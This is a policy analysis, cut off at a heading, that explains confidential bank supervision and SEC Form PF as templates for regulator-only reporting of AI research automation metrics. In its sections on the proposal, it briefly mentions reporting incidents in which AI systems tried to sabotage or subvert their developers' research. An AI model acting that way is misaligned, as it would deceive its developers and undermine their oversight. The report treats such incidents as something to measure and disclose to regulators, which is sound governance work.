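# Confidential Bank Supervision and Form PF as Templates for Regulator-Only AI Metrics

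## What would it mean to copy financial secrecy for AI research metrics?

Under regulator-only reporting, a firm must give information to government agencies, which may share it among themselves but may not publish it firm by firm. US financial agencies use this arrangement widely. Bank examiners write reports and ratings, known as confidential supervisory information (CSI), that the bank itself may not freely disclose. Advisers to private funds (hedge funds, private equity funds and similar pools closed to the general public) file a confidential form, Form PF, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Policy researchers have recently proposed that governments also collect confidential figures from the leading AI companies on how much they use AI to do AI research. Finance is a natural source of precedents because both of its arrangements have run long enough to have a record of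 successes and failures.

### Who oversees what

Rule-writing and supervision are different jobs, though the same agency often does both. A rule applies to a whole class of firms, such as a requirement that all banks of a certain kind hold a minimum amount of capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first). Supervision is continuing oversight of one firm by officials who can inspect its records and press it to change. A bank supervisor can read the loan files, tell the managers that their controls are poor, and come back later to check whether they have fixed them. Form PF involves much less contact. An adviser files it, and the exchange ends there unless the SEC follows up. An AI regime modelled on Form PF would need a form and some analysts, while one modelled on bank supervision would need examiners with access to the companies.

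Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, oversees the holding companies that own banks, as well as some state-chartered banks, and lends to banks in a crisis. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, oversees banks with a national charter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and oversees state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. The SEC regulates securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and many other derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Both commissions exist mainly to protect investors and keep trading fair, not to keep any particular firm alive. Since 2010, the heads of these agencies have also met as the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), chaired by the Treasury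 Secretary, to watch for risks to the whole financial system. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), inside the Treasury, analyses data for the council.

### What regulators could not see before 2008

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed in 1998, although regulators already held data on its risks. At the end of 1997 its assets were about 28 times its capital, so a fall of less than 4% in their value would have wiped the capital out. Russia stopped paying its debts in August 1998, investors sold risky assets, and LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month. In September fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a collapse, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the General Accounting Office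 (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reports that the CFTC had held the 28-to-1 figure since March 1998, in an annual statement that also listed derivatives with a face value above $1 trillion. CFTC staff received more than 1,000 such statements a year and checked them for improper conduct, but had no authority to judge whether a fund was taking too much risk. Bank examiners looked at what LTCM owed each bank after deducting collateral, which made the fund seem a minor customer. The SEC could not see into the unregistered affiliates through which securities firms did much of their business with LTCM. No regulator thought its information worth passing to the others, and GAO doubted that full sharing would have been enough, because the agencies relied on exposures net of collateral.

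The same gaps remained ten years later. Lehman Brothers, which had matched LTCM's 28-to-1 leverage in GAO's comparison of 1998 figures, failed in September 2008, and no agency had a full record of who held derivatives contracts with it. The insurer AIG needed a federal rescue that same week, largely because of derivatives sold by a lightly supervised subsidiary. Many hedge fund advisers still did not have to register with the SEC. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created FSOC and OFR, brought most of the larger private fund advisers under SEC registration, and directed the commissions to collect data from them on systemic risk. The resulting rule, which the CFTC (2011) announced in October 2011, required SEC-registered advisers with at least $150 million in private fund assets to report periodically to the SEC, for FSOC's use. In April 2026 the two commissions proposed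 raising that threshold to $1 billion, according to Newsfile's *SEC and CFTC Jointly Propose Amendments to Reduce Private Fund Reporting Burdens* (2026).

### Public, confidential or nothing

Keeping hedge fund reports secret was a choice. In 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, had first recommended making more frequent and meaningful information on hedge funds public. It reasoned that lenders and trading partners are the main check on a fund's borrowing and need this information to limit it. A group of twelve large banks proposed instead that firms tell regulators about their biggest exposures voluntarily, informally and in confidence. GAO objected that firms could then withhold whatever they liked and regulators could not verify what they did report. Form PF combined mandatory reporting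 with the confidentiality the banks had proposed.

Each arrangement lets different people act. If a firm must publish, investors, journalists, academics and rivals can all use the figures, and any of them may catch a mistake. If a firm has no duty to report, outsiders learn only what it chooses to tell them and what leaks. Regulator-only reporting can give officials facts that a firm would strongly resist publishing, but people outside government have little means of telling whether anyone read the data. LTCM is an awkward precedent because the CFTC already had a copy of its accounts, which included the alarming number.

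### AI research automation and research speedup

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of building and improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing and debugging the code), running them, and analysing the results. Automation can range from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI agents doing everything. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, instead counts any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development, including the design of better chips. Its definition covers work that makes AI more capable, whereas Chan and colleagues also count research on safety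 and security. A reporting rule would have to settle these differences before two companies' figures could be compared.

Research speedup is how many times faster AI research proceeds because of AI tools, and the number means little until one knows what is going faster. A machine learning researcher at the Georgetown workshop described a task speedup when he said that on well-chosen tasks AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A worker's overall speedup is smaller if AI speeds up only some of the work. If such tasks fill half of a researcher's week and AI does them ten times faster, a week's work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so the worker's speedup is about 1.8. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the worker's speedup is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). The speedup in overall progress may be smaller than the worker's, because experiments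 have to wait for computing power, or larger, if a company can run many AI researchers in parallel around the clock.

Chan and colleagues mention that governments could use such figures to decide what companies should report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. These uses reflect a worry that governments could be taken by surprise. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously inside a company while outsiders notice little until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world. Officials would then have less time to respond, and the company's own staff might understand less of how it built its models. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely this is. Toner and colleagues also concede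 that better data may not settle the argument, because optimists and doubters start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Filings would therefore be of limited use for forecasting, but a company's own records could partly answer other questions, such as whether human review is keeping up with the volume of AI-written code.

Companies publish some numbers, such as Alphabet's statement, cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI generates half of the new code at Google. But that share doesn't measure how much AI speeds up a task or a worker, and firms choose which numbers to release. Toner and colleagues argue that voluntary releases are patchy because companies have little incentive to collect the data, the details of how they use their own models may be a competitive advantage, and they may prefer figures that support a story for investors. Some figures would also embarrass the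 company. For example, a count of the times an AI system tried to sabotage its developer's experiments could undermine customers' confidence and point attackers to weak spots.

### The proposal

The recommendation to test comes from a paper by Chan and colleagues, released in March 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They describe fourteen metrics and give separate advice to companies, governments and independent researchers. They write that governments should develop systems for confidential reporting, "potentially in the form of industry-wide aggregates" (totals or averages over several firms). They name four promising candidates: how far AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research process, how companies divide computing power among activities, and the share of research spending that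 goes to computing rather than people.

None of the four measures research speedup. Staff estimates of their own speedup are among the fourteen metrics, but Chan and colleagues rate these estimates as low in sensitivity because a competitor would learn little from such subjective data. They rate the role of AI in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive. By these ratings, the numbers that bear most directly on speedup need secrecy least, and the case for a confidential channel rests mostly on figures about decisions, incidents and resources.

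The phrase about aggregates could also describe two different systems. Officials might see each company's figures and publish only the total, or they might receive only the total. Finance works the first way, because supervisors and the SEC hold data on individual firms. The table compares the two financial models with an AI filing built on the four candidates. The filing would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

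| | Bank supervision | Form PF | Hypothetical AI filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Banks and their holding companies | SEC-registered advisers with at least $150 million in private fund assets | Frontier developers |
| What | Regular financial reports, plus whatever examiners ask to see | Fund size, borrowing, exposures and counterparties | AI's role in major decisions, subversion incidents, use of computing power, computing's share of research spending |
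| To whom | Federal Reserve, OCC or FDIC | SEC, for use by FSOC and the CFTC | No agency chosen |
| What the public sees | Financial statements, but no examination reports or ratings | Industry totals, but no adviser's filing | Possibly industry-wide totals |

An agency could start without a new law. Toner and colleagues point to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that already has voluntary technical partnerships with AI companies, and to the Defense Production Act, which they think the government could use to compel private disclosure. Participants in their workshop disagreed on whether reporting should be mandatory and how much should be public. Some with government experience praised the information that companies already share informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty could leave companies' lawyers to decide what to share.

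Verification is a harder problem than legal authority. Chan and colleagues would measure AI's part in high-stakes decisions by surveying the researchers involved, but they acknowledge that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate it. The Federal Reserve used a similar approach in late 1997 and early 1998, when it surveyed several large banks about their dealings with hedge funds, including LTCM. The banks' answers indicated that their procedures were adequate, but GAO notes that examiners did not independently check the banks' actual credit practices at the time. When examiners did so after LTCM's rescue, they found that the banks had failed to investigate the fund properly and had relied on its collateral instead.

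## How does the law keep bank examination findings secret?

### From the visit to the file

Federal law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, so they do not have to rely on what the bank chooses to report. Other statutes give similar powers over other banks. On-site examinations normally take place every 12 months. Smaller banks in good condition qualify for an 18-month cycle, and a new rule may extend it to nearly 200 more, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. Teams of examiners work on site at the largest banks all year.

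Suppose examiners read a national bank's loan files and find that the bank has lent heavily against office buildings without updating its valuations as rents fell. They discuss the problem with the loan officers and then with senior managers, who can correct mistakes of fact. They put their conclusion in the report of examination, which goes to the bank's board of directors but not to its depositors or ordinary shareholders.

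The report also grades the bank under a system called CAMELS, after the initials of its six components:

- Capital adequacy: how much loss the owners' money could absorb.
- Asset quality: how likely borrowers are to repay, and whether the bank has set enough aside for those who will not.
- Management: how well directors and managers identify and control the bank's risks.
- Earnings: whether profits are large and steady enough to support the bank and add to its capital.
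- Liquidity: whether the bank could meet withdrawals without selling assets at a heavy loss.
- Sensitivity to market risk: how much a change in interest rates or other market prices would hurt it.

Examiners grade each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the bank a composite grade on the same scale, according to Duane Morris' *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). The composite is a judgement, so a bank with one very bad component can get a composite grade worse than the average of its component grades. In the example, the old valuations would count against asset quality, and also against management if the directors had no system for noticing them.

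CAMELS covers more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) explains that the ratings can affect merger approvals, new branches and exposure to enforcement. A poor rating can therefore hold up a merger, and the bank is not allowed to tell its own shareholders why. Each quarter the FDIC publishes the number and combined assets of banks with a composite rating of 4 or 5, without naming them.

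In May 2026 the FFIEC (2026), the council where the agencies agree on common examination standards, proposed tying bank grades more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition. Examiners would also stop giving special weight to the management component when they set the composite grade, according to Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026). Banks have long complained about how examiners use that component.

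If the weakness is serious enough, examiners issue a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA), a formal demand that the bank fix it. An OCC and FDIC rule narrows the grounds for an MRA from 2 November 2026. Examiners will have to find either a violation of banking law or imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). They can record a lesser weakness as a "supervisory observation", which requires no corrective action. To issue an MRA in the example, they would have to argue that the old valuations could be hiding material losses.

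The bank answers an MRA in writing, usually with a plan and a timetable, and examiners later check whether it has done the work. If it has not, the agency can take formal enforcement action, which is partly public because the law requires the agencies to publish final enforcement orders. A consent order stays secret during negotiation and becomes public once both sides have signed it, as the OCC (2026) explains in the notice proposing its new disclosure rule.

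The file now holds the report, the ratings, the MRA and the bank's reply, all of which are CSI. Under the OCC's proposal, the loan records are not CSI in the bank's hands, because the bank made them for its own business purposes, but the copies in the OCC's files are. The reply to the MRA is CSI in both places, because the bank wrote it for its supervisor. Internal documents that discuss regulatory problems are a harder case, and Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) doubts that the proposal makes their status much clearer. If AI regulation copied this rule, an AI company could still publish research metrics that it had compiled for its own use, but not the regulator's opinion of them.

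### Whom each law binds

Several laws protect the file, and they restrain different people.

| Law | What it does | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rules: 12 CFR 4 (OCC), 12 CFR 261 (Federal Reserve), 12 CFR 309 (FDIC) | Forbid disclosure without the agency's approval, with exceptions | Banks, their staff, other holders of the material, and agency employees |
| Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905 | Makes it a crime to disclose firms' confidential business information without legal authority | Federal employees |
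| FOIA Exemptions 5 and 8 | Let an agency refuse a public request for records | People requesting records |
| Bank examination privilege | Lets an agency resist disclosure in a lawsuit | Parties to the lawsuit |
| 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) | Preserves a bank's legal privileges when it gives documents to a supervisor | Opponents who would argue that the bank had given up the privilege |
| 12 U.S.C. 1821(t) | Preserves an agency's privileges when it shares documents with another federal agency | Opponents who would argue that the agency had given up the privilege |

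The agencies' rules bar a bank from disclosing examination findings, and a bank that breaks them risks civil enforcement by its supervisor. In the agencies' view, the rules still apply to a leaked report, so a consultant or journalist who obtains one may not pass it on. The Trade Secrets Act applies to federal employees, not banks. An employee who discloses a firm's trade secrets or private financial details faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the job.

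FOIA works differently, because its exemptions permit secrecy but do not require it, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Exemption 8 covers material contained in or related to examination, operating or condition reports that an agency responsible for supervising financial institutions prepares or uses. Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that an agency could withhold in litigation. An agency can therefore choose to publish examination material if no other law forbids it, as the Federal Reserve did with its records on Silicon Valley Bank after that bank failed in 2023.

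The bank examination privilege limits what people can obtain in a lawsuit. Suppose the example bank loses money on its office loans, and shareholders sue the directors and ask for the examination report. The privilege comes from court decisions, and the best known is *In re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1992. It protects the agency's opinions and recommendations and the bank's responses to them, but not purely factual material, so the shareholders would have a better chance of obtaining the number of loans with old valuations than the examiners' opinion of the managers. A judge can still order disclosure of opinions for good cause, after weighing the seriousness of the case, the availability of other evidence and the risk of making officials timid. The privilege belongs to the agency, so the bank cannot waive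 it.

An agency also cannot use its own rules to stop a court from obtaining documents. In 1995, in a dispute between Procter & Gamble and Bankers Trust, another federal appeals court held that the Federal Reserve could not use a regulation to direct a bank to disobey a court order to produce documents. The OCC's proposed rule would allow disclosure under a federal court order, as long as the OCC had a chance to appear and object.

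The two waiver statutes let banks and agencies share privileged documents without losing the privilege. Normally, a person who shows a lawyer's advice to an outsider loses the right to keep it from other people. If the example bank's lawyers had written a memo on whether the old valuations broke the law, the bank might hesitate to show it to an examiner, since the shareholders could then demand it. Section 1828(x), which Congress added in 2006, removes that risk for documents that a bank gives to its supervisors. Section 1821(t) gives agencies the same protection, so the OCC can pass its report to the FDIC or the Justice Department and still assert the privilege against the shareholders.

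These protections would not automatically extend to AI companies. Exemption 8 covers only agencies that supervise financial institutions, and section 1828(x) covers only documents submitted to banking and consumer finance authorities. Congress would have to write equivalents for an AI regulator, or the regulator would have to rely on more general exemptions.

### Who owns the findings, and whom a bank may tell

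Under the OCC's current rule, examination material is the OCC's property, and the Federal Reserve's rule has a similar provision. The OCC's rule also refers to 18 U.S.C. 641, the statute against stealing or misusing government property, which suggests that a banker who shares a report without permission might go to prison. A federal appeals court weakened that theory in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022) by holding that a health agency's confidential plans for a regulation were not its property under the statute.

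The three agencies differ on whom a bank may tell without their approval. A national bank may share the findings, when business requires it, with its directors, officers, employees, lawyers and auditors, and in some cases with consultants. As written, the FDIC's rule is the strictest. It provides for disclosure without approval only to the bank's own personnel and its majority holding company, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026). The Federal Reserve's rule, which it rewrote in 2020, also allows disclosure to affiliates and, under written agreements, to outside lawyers, auditors and other service providers. None of the three agencies lets a bank announce its own rating.

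### The official reasons for secrecy

Regulators give two main reasons for this secrecy, candour and the fear of runs. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), a bulletin to bankers, describes the candid exchange of information as the basis of effective supervision. If reports became public, examiners might soften their criticism and managers might volunteer less. In the example, a loan officer who expected the conversation to appear in a newspaper would have good reason not to mention the buildings that worried her most.

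A published criticism could also do more damage than the weakness behind it. Depositors with balances above the insurance limit might withdraw their money when they read about the office loans, and the bank could then fail before it could fix them. Senator Bill Hagerty (2026), who wants the rules loosened, adds that examiners often see proprietary business information and sensitive risk-management material.

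The OCC now thinks its own rule goes too far. It argues that secrecy stops banks from sharing findings with people who could help fix the problems, and prevents the public from judging how well the agency supervises. It also admits that banks have an incentive to get around the rule because this information is needed in merger talks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, has linked reform to preventing abuse by supervisors, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026). A bank that thinks an examiner has treated it unfairly can appeal within the agency, but it cannot publish the report for outsiders to judge.

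Both sides of this argument rest mainly on experience and plausible reasoning. The OCC does not say how much less bankers would tell examiners if more people could read the findings. Knowing that would settle how much secrecy supervision needs.

### The 2026 proposals

Two of the three agencies have proposed relaxing their rules. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), published on 30 June, would be the first significant revision of its rules in about 30 years. The OCC's proposal followed on 5 August. Both would let banks share findings for defined purposes without asking the agency first, and most recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the agency could enforce in court.

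| Recipient or record | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Allowed, with no confidentiality agreement | Allowed, with no confidentiality agreement |
| Lawyers, auditors and other service providers | Allowed under a confidentiality agreement | Allowed for US-incorporated firms with a contract, a business need and a confidentiality agreement |
| Candidates for senior executive posts | After a job offer | Once interviews have begun and the board approves, one candidate at a time for each post |
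| Possible merger partners | Up to three in five years, with no limit once there is a signed merger agreement | Up to three for each transaction, during good-faith negotiations |
| Majority shareholders | Allowed under a confidentiality agreement | Under consideration |
| Records more than 25 years old | The bank may generally disclose them | The OCC would generally release them on a FOIA request |

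The OCC attaches conditions to sharing examination findings in merger talks. A buyer would have to waive any claim against the OCC over the findings' accuracy, and the parties could not mention the findings in their contract. The OCC fears that otherwise a buyer might make the deal depend on a better rating, giving the seller a reason to press the examiners for one.

Service providers would have to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if they were the bank itself. Simpson Thacher expects this to be controversial and to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026) adds that banks would have to watch more closely how recipients use the findings, because a company that received them for a merger might trade on them elsewhere.

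The OCC would also let a bank give findings to a non-profit body, such as a university or trade association, which could combine anonymised data from several banks and publish the result, or use it to argue for its members. The bank and the non-profit would need a written agreement describing a specific, time-limited data collection. This resembles the industry-wide aggregates that Chan and colleagues suggest for AI, except that a private body would combine the data and each bank could decide whether to take part.

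Sharing between regulators would get its own procedure. At present a national bank generally needs the OCC's approval before it gives examination findings to another agency. Under the proposal, it would send the OCC written notice with a copy of the material, and could go ahead if the OCC did not object within a fixed period:

- For the Federal Reserve, the period is 15 days, and the information must be necessary for the Federal Reserve's statutory duties.
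- For the FDIC, it is also 15 days, but the FDIC must first demand the information for specific work, such as handling a failing bank or setting deposit insurance charges.
- For other federal agencies, it is 30 days. The agency must demand the information and sign an agreement not to disclose it, which the OCC could enforce in court.

Each period would start when the OCC acknowledged the notice, and the OCC could shorten the period. The OCC could also send the findings to another agency itself, unless a law prohibited it. The procedure would remove a delay, but the OCC could still stop a bank from answering another regulator's questions directly.

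Under the OCC's version of the 25-year limit, the agency could still withhold an older record if a FOIA exemption applied and there was good cause, for example because the record contained personal details. The OCC reasons that after 25 years most of the people involved will have left and most of the criticisms will no longer apply, so release would neither discourage candour nor frighten customers. FOIA already sets the same age limit on the privilege for officials' internal deliberations under Exemption 5. A report written in September 2008 would reach the limit in September 2033. Release then would help historians of the financial crisis but come too late to hold the supervisors of the time to account.

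The OCC would also delete the reference to section 641 from its rule because, it says, the threat of prosecution has discouraged lawful sharing. It could still refer an extreme case to the Justice Department. Once a bank had lawfully received a report, the OCC's property right in that copy would be limited to restricting further disclosure. The FDIC has not proposed a similar deletion of the section 641 reference, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

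Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October 2026, after the FDIC extended its original August deadline. On 19 October Meyerson and Allexon (2026), in *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues*, still described the OCC's rule as a proposal, and the FDIC had not published a final rule either. The Federal Reserve has not gone beyond the review of its rules that Bowman announced in January, and in August Simpson Thacher described a change to them as only a possibility. If the OCC finalises its rule first, a banking group could share findings about its national bank under the new exceptions while the Federal Reserve's older rule still governed findings about its holding company.

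## How does Form PF work?

### The statute

The legal basis for Form PF is section 204(b) of the Investment Advisers Act, which Congress added through the Dodd-Frank Act. The U.S. Code's *Reports by investment advisers* lets the SEC require registered advisers to keep records and file reports on their private funds, either to protect investors or to help FSOC assess systemic risk. A fund is usually a separate legal entity from its adviser, the company that manages the money, so the statute treats the fund's records as the adviser's own.

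Congress requires advisers to describe, for each fund, at least its assets, its borrowing (including leverage that does not appear on a balance sheet), its exposure to counterparties (the firms it trades with, lends to or borrows from), its positions, and its trading and valuation practices. Advisers must also describe any side letters, which are private agreements that give some investors better terms than others. The SEC can add items after consulting FSOC, and can require more from some types or sizes of adviser. It must also inspect fund records periodically, so its staff can compare a filing with the fund's books.

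Form PF filings have stronger secrecy protections than bank examination reports. Regardless of other laws, the SEC "may not be compelled to disclose" a filing, and the statute exempts filings from FOIA at the SEC and at any agency that receives them. Unlike a banking agency, the SEC must obey a federal court order to disclose filings only if the United States or the SEC brought the case, so investors who sue a hedge fund cannot get its filings from the SEC.

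The SEC must give FSOC any Form PF reports the council considers necessary to assess a fund's systemic risk. The SEC also cannot use the statute to withhold filings from Congress, if Congress agrees to keep them confidential, or from a federal agency or self-regulatory organisation (an industry body with legal powers over its members) that needs them for its own work. This provision does not cover state or foreign regulators. Every agency that receives a filing must protect it to the SEC's standard, and the SEC asks each agency to confirm that it has suitable controls before sending it anything.

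A separate clause limits what the SEC may choose to publish by requiring it to treat an adviser's "proprietary information" like facts found in an examination, which the Act generally keeps confidential. The definition includes trading strategies, trading data, "analytical or research methodologies", and hardware or software containing intellectual property, and the SEC can extend it. An AI statute could reuse the wording on research methods and software almost unchanged.

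Section 204(b) does not stop an adviser from showing its own filing to an investor or a lender. A bank may not do this with its examination report, which contains an official's judgement as well as the bank's own facts. The statute gives outsiders one limited way to check whether the filings are used, by requiring the SEC to report to Congress each year on how it has used them to monitor markets and protect investors.

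### Who files, and when

An adviser must file if it is registered with the SEC, manages at least one private fund and, together with related companies, met the $150 million threshold at the end of its last fiscal year, according to the instructions in the SEC's *Form PF*. An adviser also registered with the CFTC files once, and the SEC passes the data on. Larger advisers answer more questions, and some file more often. The size tests and numbers below come from the SEC and CFTC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026), the April proposal to cut the form back. The deadlines come from RIA Compliance Consultants' *Frequently Asked Questions*.

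| Tier | Size test | Advisers, early 2025 | Sections | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller private fund advisers | At least $150 million in private fund assets | About 2,900 | 1 | Annually, within 120 days of the fiscal year-end |
| Large hedge fund advisers | At least $1.5 billion in hedge fund assets, and at least one fund with net assets of $500 million | 617 | 1, 2 and 5 | Quarterly, within 60 days; section 5 within 72 hours of an event |
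| Large liquidity fund advisers | At least $1 billion in liquidity funds and money market funds | 20 | 1 and 3 | Quarterly |
| Large private equity fund advisers | At least $2 billion in private equity fund assets | 541 | 1 and 4 | Annually, within 120 days of the fiscal year-end |

Liquidity funds are private funds that resemble money market funds. A few advisers belong to more than one of the large tiers.

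Section 1 covers every fund's type, gross and net assets, borrowing, performance, and dependence on a few investors. Hedge fund advisers also report each hedge fund's strategy, main exposures and counterparties. Section 2 applies only to "qualifying hedge funds", which have net assets of at least $500 million. For each of these, the adviser reports month by month what the fund owns and has bet against, how it finances itself, how quickly it could sell its assets, and how quickly its investors could withdraw their money.

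Form PF's filing deadlines allow data to be months old when it reaches the SEC, which is long enough for a fund to change its whole portfolio. An annual filer's figures for 31 December may not arrive until the end of April, and a large hedge fund adviser's figures for 31 March may not arrive until the end of May.

### One fund on the form

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an adviser runs a single hedge fund that buys government bonds with borrowed money and sells bond futures, a position that gains value when bond prices fall. The fund expects to profit from small differences between bond and futures prices.

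| Item reported | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Net assets (the investors' money) | $1 billion |
| Borrowing | $3 billion |
| Gross assets (bonds) | $4 billion |
| Face value of futures sold | $3.6 billion |
| Amount owed to the largest lender, Bank X | $1.8 billion |
| Share of net assets investors could withdraw within 30 days | 60% |
| Share of net assets the fund could turn into cash within 30 days | 45% |
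| Effect of a one-point rise in interest rates on the bonds | A loss of $200 million |
| Effect of the same rise on the futures | A gain of $180 million |

The adviser counts as large because the size test uses gross assets, and its $4 billion is above the $1.5 billion threshold. It therefore files every quarter and completes section 2.

An analyst at the SEC would probably start with leverage. The fund's gross assets are 4 times its net assets, compared with 28 times for Long-Term Capital Management. Futures tie up little cash and hardly show in gross assets, so the analyst would also add their face value, which brings total exposure to $7.6 billion, or 7.6 times net assets. This second ratio overstates the danger as long as the futures offset the bonds, but the first leaves out the futures altogether.

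The fund's interest-rate losses depend heavily on that offset. If both sides behave as expected, a one-point rise costs the fund $20 million, or 2% of its net assets. If the futures gain only half as much as expected, the loss is $110 million, or 11%. The SEC can calculate this larger loss, which a single net figure would hide, because large hedge fund advisers separately report the effect of a market shock on long positions (assets owned) and short positions (bets on a fall).

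Investors could ask for $600 million within 30 days, but the fund could raise only $450 million in that time. If they all asked at once, the fund would be $150 million short and would have to borrow more, sell bonds at a discount or suspend withdrawals. This calculation assumes that lenders keep renewing their loans. Bank X supplies 60% of the borrowing, and if it refused to renew, the fund would need $1.8 billion, almost twice its net assets.

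Each lender knows what a fund owes it, but may not know what the fund owes others. The SEC can see all the fund's main lenders and add up what many funds owe to a given bank. No single bank could have done that for LTCM's lenders in 1998.

### Reports within 72 hours

Quarterly filings would reveal a collapse weeks after it happened, so in May 2023 the SEC added current reports for qualifying hedge funds. The requirement took effect on 11 December 2023 as section 5 of the form. The SEC had first proposed a deadline of one business day. The IAA, a trade association of investment advisers, objected to that deadline and urged the SEC not to collect more sensitive proprietary information than it needed. The final rule requires a report "as soon as practicable", and within 72 hours at the latest.

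Advisers have to estimate each fund's value every day to know when they must report, according to SRZ's *SEC Form PF Reporting Changes Effective Dec. 11* (2023). The table lists the triggers and how the April 2026 proposal would change them. Margin is the collateral that a lender or trading partner demands, and a prime broker is a firm, usually a large bank, that lends to hedge funds and holds their securities.

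| Trigger | April 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| An investment loss of 20% or more | Keep, and add details of the position that contributed most |
| A significant increase in margin or collateral | Keep |
| The fund defaults on a margin call or cannot meet one | Delete |
| A counterparty defaults | Keep |
| A prime broker ends or materially restricts the relationship | Keep |
| A significant disruption to the fund's critical operations | Narrow the definition |
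| Large withdrawal requests | Keep |
| The fund cannot pay withdrawals, or suspends them for more than five business days | Keep only the suspension |

The invented fund would have to report a loss of about $200 million. Without the futures, a 5% fall in the price of its bonds would be enough to cause a loss that large.

The SEC had expected about 60 current reports a year and now puts the number at about 258. Each costs an adviser an estimated $8,873, mostly in staff time. The proposal would cut the number to about 94, largely by having fewer advisers in the large tier. It would also drop the words "as soon as practicable", because advisers say they pay lawyers to interpret the phrase while managing a crisis.

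The case for dropping the margin trigger is weaker. The SEC argues that a fund that cannot meet a margin call has usually had a large loss or a large margin increase, and so will have to report anyway. But a fund with little spare cash could miss a margin call after a modest loss, and this trigger exists to catch such cases. In 2023 the SEC declined to limit the trigger to large defaults because it feared missing early signs of contagion. The SEC also says it has received few of these reports, so removing the trigger would save advisers little beyond the cost of monitoring for it.

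Private equity advisers have had a similar duty with a longer deadline since December 2023. They have 60 days after the end of a quarter to report events such as investors removing a fund's manager. The SEC receives about 176 of these reports a year and proposes to abolish them.

### From filings to public statistics

SEC staff combine the filings into a public report called Private Funds Statistics, which gives totals by type of fund for each calendar quarter. Since advisers have different fiscal years and some file only annually, the staff first match the filings to a common date. The report for the first quarter of 2025 covers 3,999 advisers and 54,039 funds.

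| Type of fund | Funds | Gross assets | Net assets | Gross divided by net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds | 9,822 | $12.59 trillion | $5.42 trillion | 2.3 |
| Private equity funds | 24,986 | $7.94 trillion | $7.28 trillion | 1.1 |
| All others | 19,231 | $4.96 trillion | $3.73 trillion | 1.3 |

The last column is simple division and only a rough guide to leverage. Gross assets include money that investors have promised but not yet paid in, which raises the ratio for private equity funds even if they have borrowed nothing. The hedge fund average also combines funds of different sizes, with a ratio of about 2.5 for qualifying hedge funds and about 1.7 for the rest.

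The staff publish only "aggregated or masked" information, so that nobody can work out an individual adviser's figures. Masking usually means withholding an entry that is based on too few advisers. If only one adviser followed a certain strategy, the total borrowing for that strategy would be that adviser's borrowing. The staff can publish a lot of detail about the 617 large hedge fund advisers before this becomes a problem, but less about the 20 large liquidity fund advisers. An AI regulator overseeing a handful of companies could publish even less.

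These statistics are useful for following the industry's growth but not for spotting an emergency. The SEC and CFTC relied on year-old figures in their April 2026 proposal. The public can also look up individual advisers on Form ADV, a separate form with general information about each adviser and its funds. Advisers that no longer had to file Form PF would still have to file Form ADV.

### The dispute over the burden

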